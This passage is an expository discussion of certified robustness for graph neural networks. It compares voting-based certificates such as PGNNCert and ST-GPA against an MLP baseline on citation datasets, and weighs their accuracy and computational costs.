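Gosch and colleagues did run such a comparison, for attacks on the graph before training. Their baseline is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that classifies each node by its features. They regard any certified accuracy below that of the MLP as trivial. Without an attack, they measured these accuracies:

| Citation network | MLP | GCN | APPNP |
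|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| CiteSeer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

The MLP is a strong baseline and even beats the GCN on CiteSeer. On Cora, it trails the GCN by much less than in the original GCN paper, probably in part because Gosch and colleagues train on 30% of the labels, which makes the features more informative. A certified GCN is useful only if its accuracy stays within this narrow range.

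On Cora-ML, a plain vote over GCNs performs worse than the MLP once the edges are divided into more than about 30 groups, and beyond 50 groups the subgraphs have almost no edges left. With 30 groups, the vote can withstand at most 15 changes, and only for nodes on which all the networks agree. Gosch and colleagues contrast this with image classification, where earlier work divided 50,000 training images into 1,000 groups and certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels. Each image can be classified on its own, but a GCN loses its main advantage without edges.

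They then tested PGNNCert with its published code and data splits, and its certified accuracy was below the MLP's accuracy on every dataset. The test comes from the developers of a competing method and covers only the second division, although they report that the two divisions perform similarly. They also limited the test to 60 groups because the code ran out of memory with more. Since changing one edge can alter two votes here, 60 groups can withstand at most 15 edge changes. More groups would raise this limit but also make the subgraphs sparser, so they are unlikely to raise PGNNCert's certified accuracy above the MLP's accuracy.

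The weakness lies in the sparse subgraphs, not in voting as such. Gosch and colleagues show this with their own method, ST-GPA, which adds artificial edges to each subgraph:

1. It trains a GNN on the subgraph and predicts a class for every node.
2. It connects pairs of nodes that the GNN most confidently places in the same class, often adding many times more edges than the original graph had.
3. It trains a second GNN on the enlarged subgraph, and this one votes.

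Each step uses data from only one group, so one changed edge still affects only one vote. The artificial edges give isolated nodes neighbours again. With 800 groups, the certified accuracy on Cora-ML and PubMed stayed above the MLP's over a range of edge changes. ST-GPA with 600 groups also beat the MLP on PGNNCert's data splits.

The advantage is modest. Across three architectures, ST-GPA reached a clean accuracy of around 76% in the edge setting, compared with 73% to 74% for the MLP on Cora-ML and PubMed. It also depends on neighbours usually belonging to the same class. In tests on artificial graphs, the method began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class and worked well when more than 70% did, and the share on Cora is 81%. Finding the artificial edges takes a lot of computation on large graphs, and Gosch and colleagues could not scale this part to a citation network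 with 169,000 nodes.

It is unclear how loose these certificates are. An attack designed against a single GCN had almost no effect on the vote. An attacker who knew the groups could have a larger effect, but nobody seems to have built such an attack yet.

These results concern poisoning, where each group has its own network with its own weights. The networks can therefore vote differently on an isolated node, so the exact majority argument for test-time voting doesn't apply. The underlying problem is the same, because most networks still receive the node without neighbours. Artificial edges might also help against test-time attacks, since an attacker who cuts a node's real edges would not remove the artificial ones.

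### What the vote costs

Both approaches trade accuracy for robustness. With noise on the features, the smoothed GCN lost at most two percentage points of accuracy in the settings that Bojchevski and colleagues compared. Noise on the edges reduced accuracy more, and the loss grew as the two probabilities rose. In voting, using more groups allows a larger certified budget but leaves each network with less of the graph.

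The second drawback is the number of runs. Random-graph certificates use a million samples per node, but each random graph provides a vote for every node at once. Certifying all test nodes of Cora-ML took Bojchevski and colleagues less than 25 minutes, or about half a second per node. Test-time voting needs only $T$ runs and no sampling, while voting against poisoning requires training $T$ networks. Gosch and colleagues measured a training time of 1.9 seconds per network on Cora-ML when adding as many artificial edges as there were real ones. At that rate, training networks for 800 groups takes about 25 minutes. On PubMed, at 9.3 seconds per network, it takes about two hours.

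Anyone who relies on such a certificate also has to use the vote for the actual predictions, which requires many runs each time. The certificate does not cover the base classifier, whose robustness has to be certified with the exact verifiers or relaxations. A single changed edge may still flip the base classifier's prediction for a node even if the vote over altered graphs withstands hundreds of changes.
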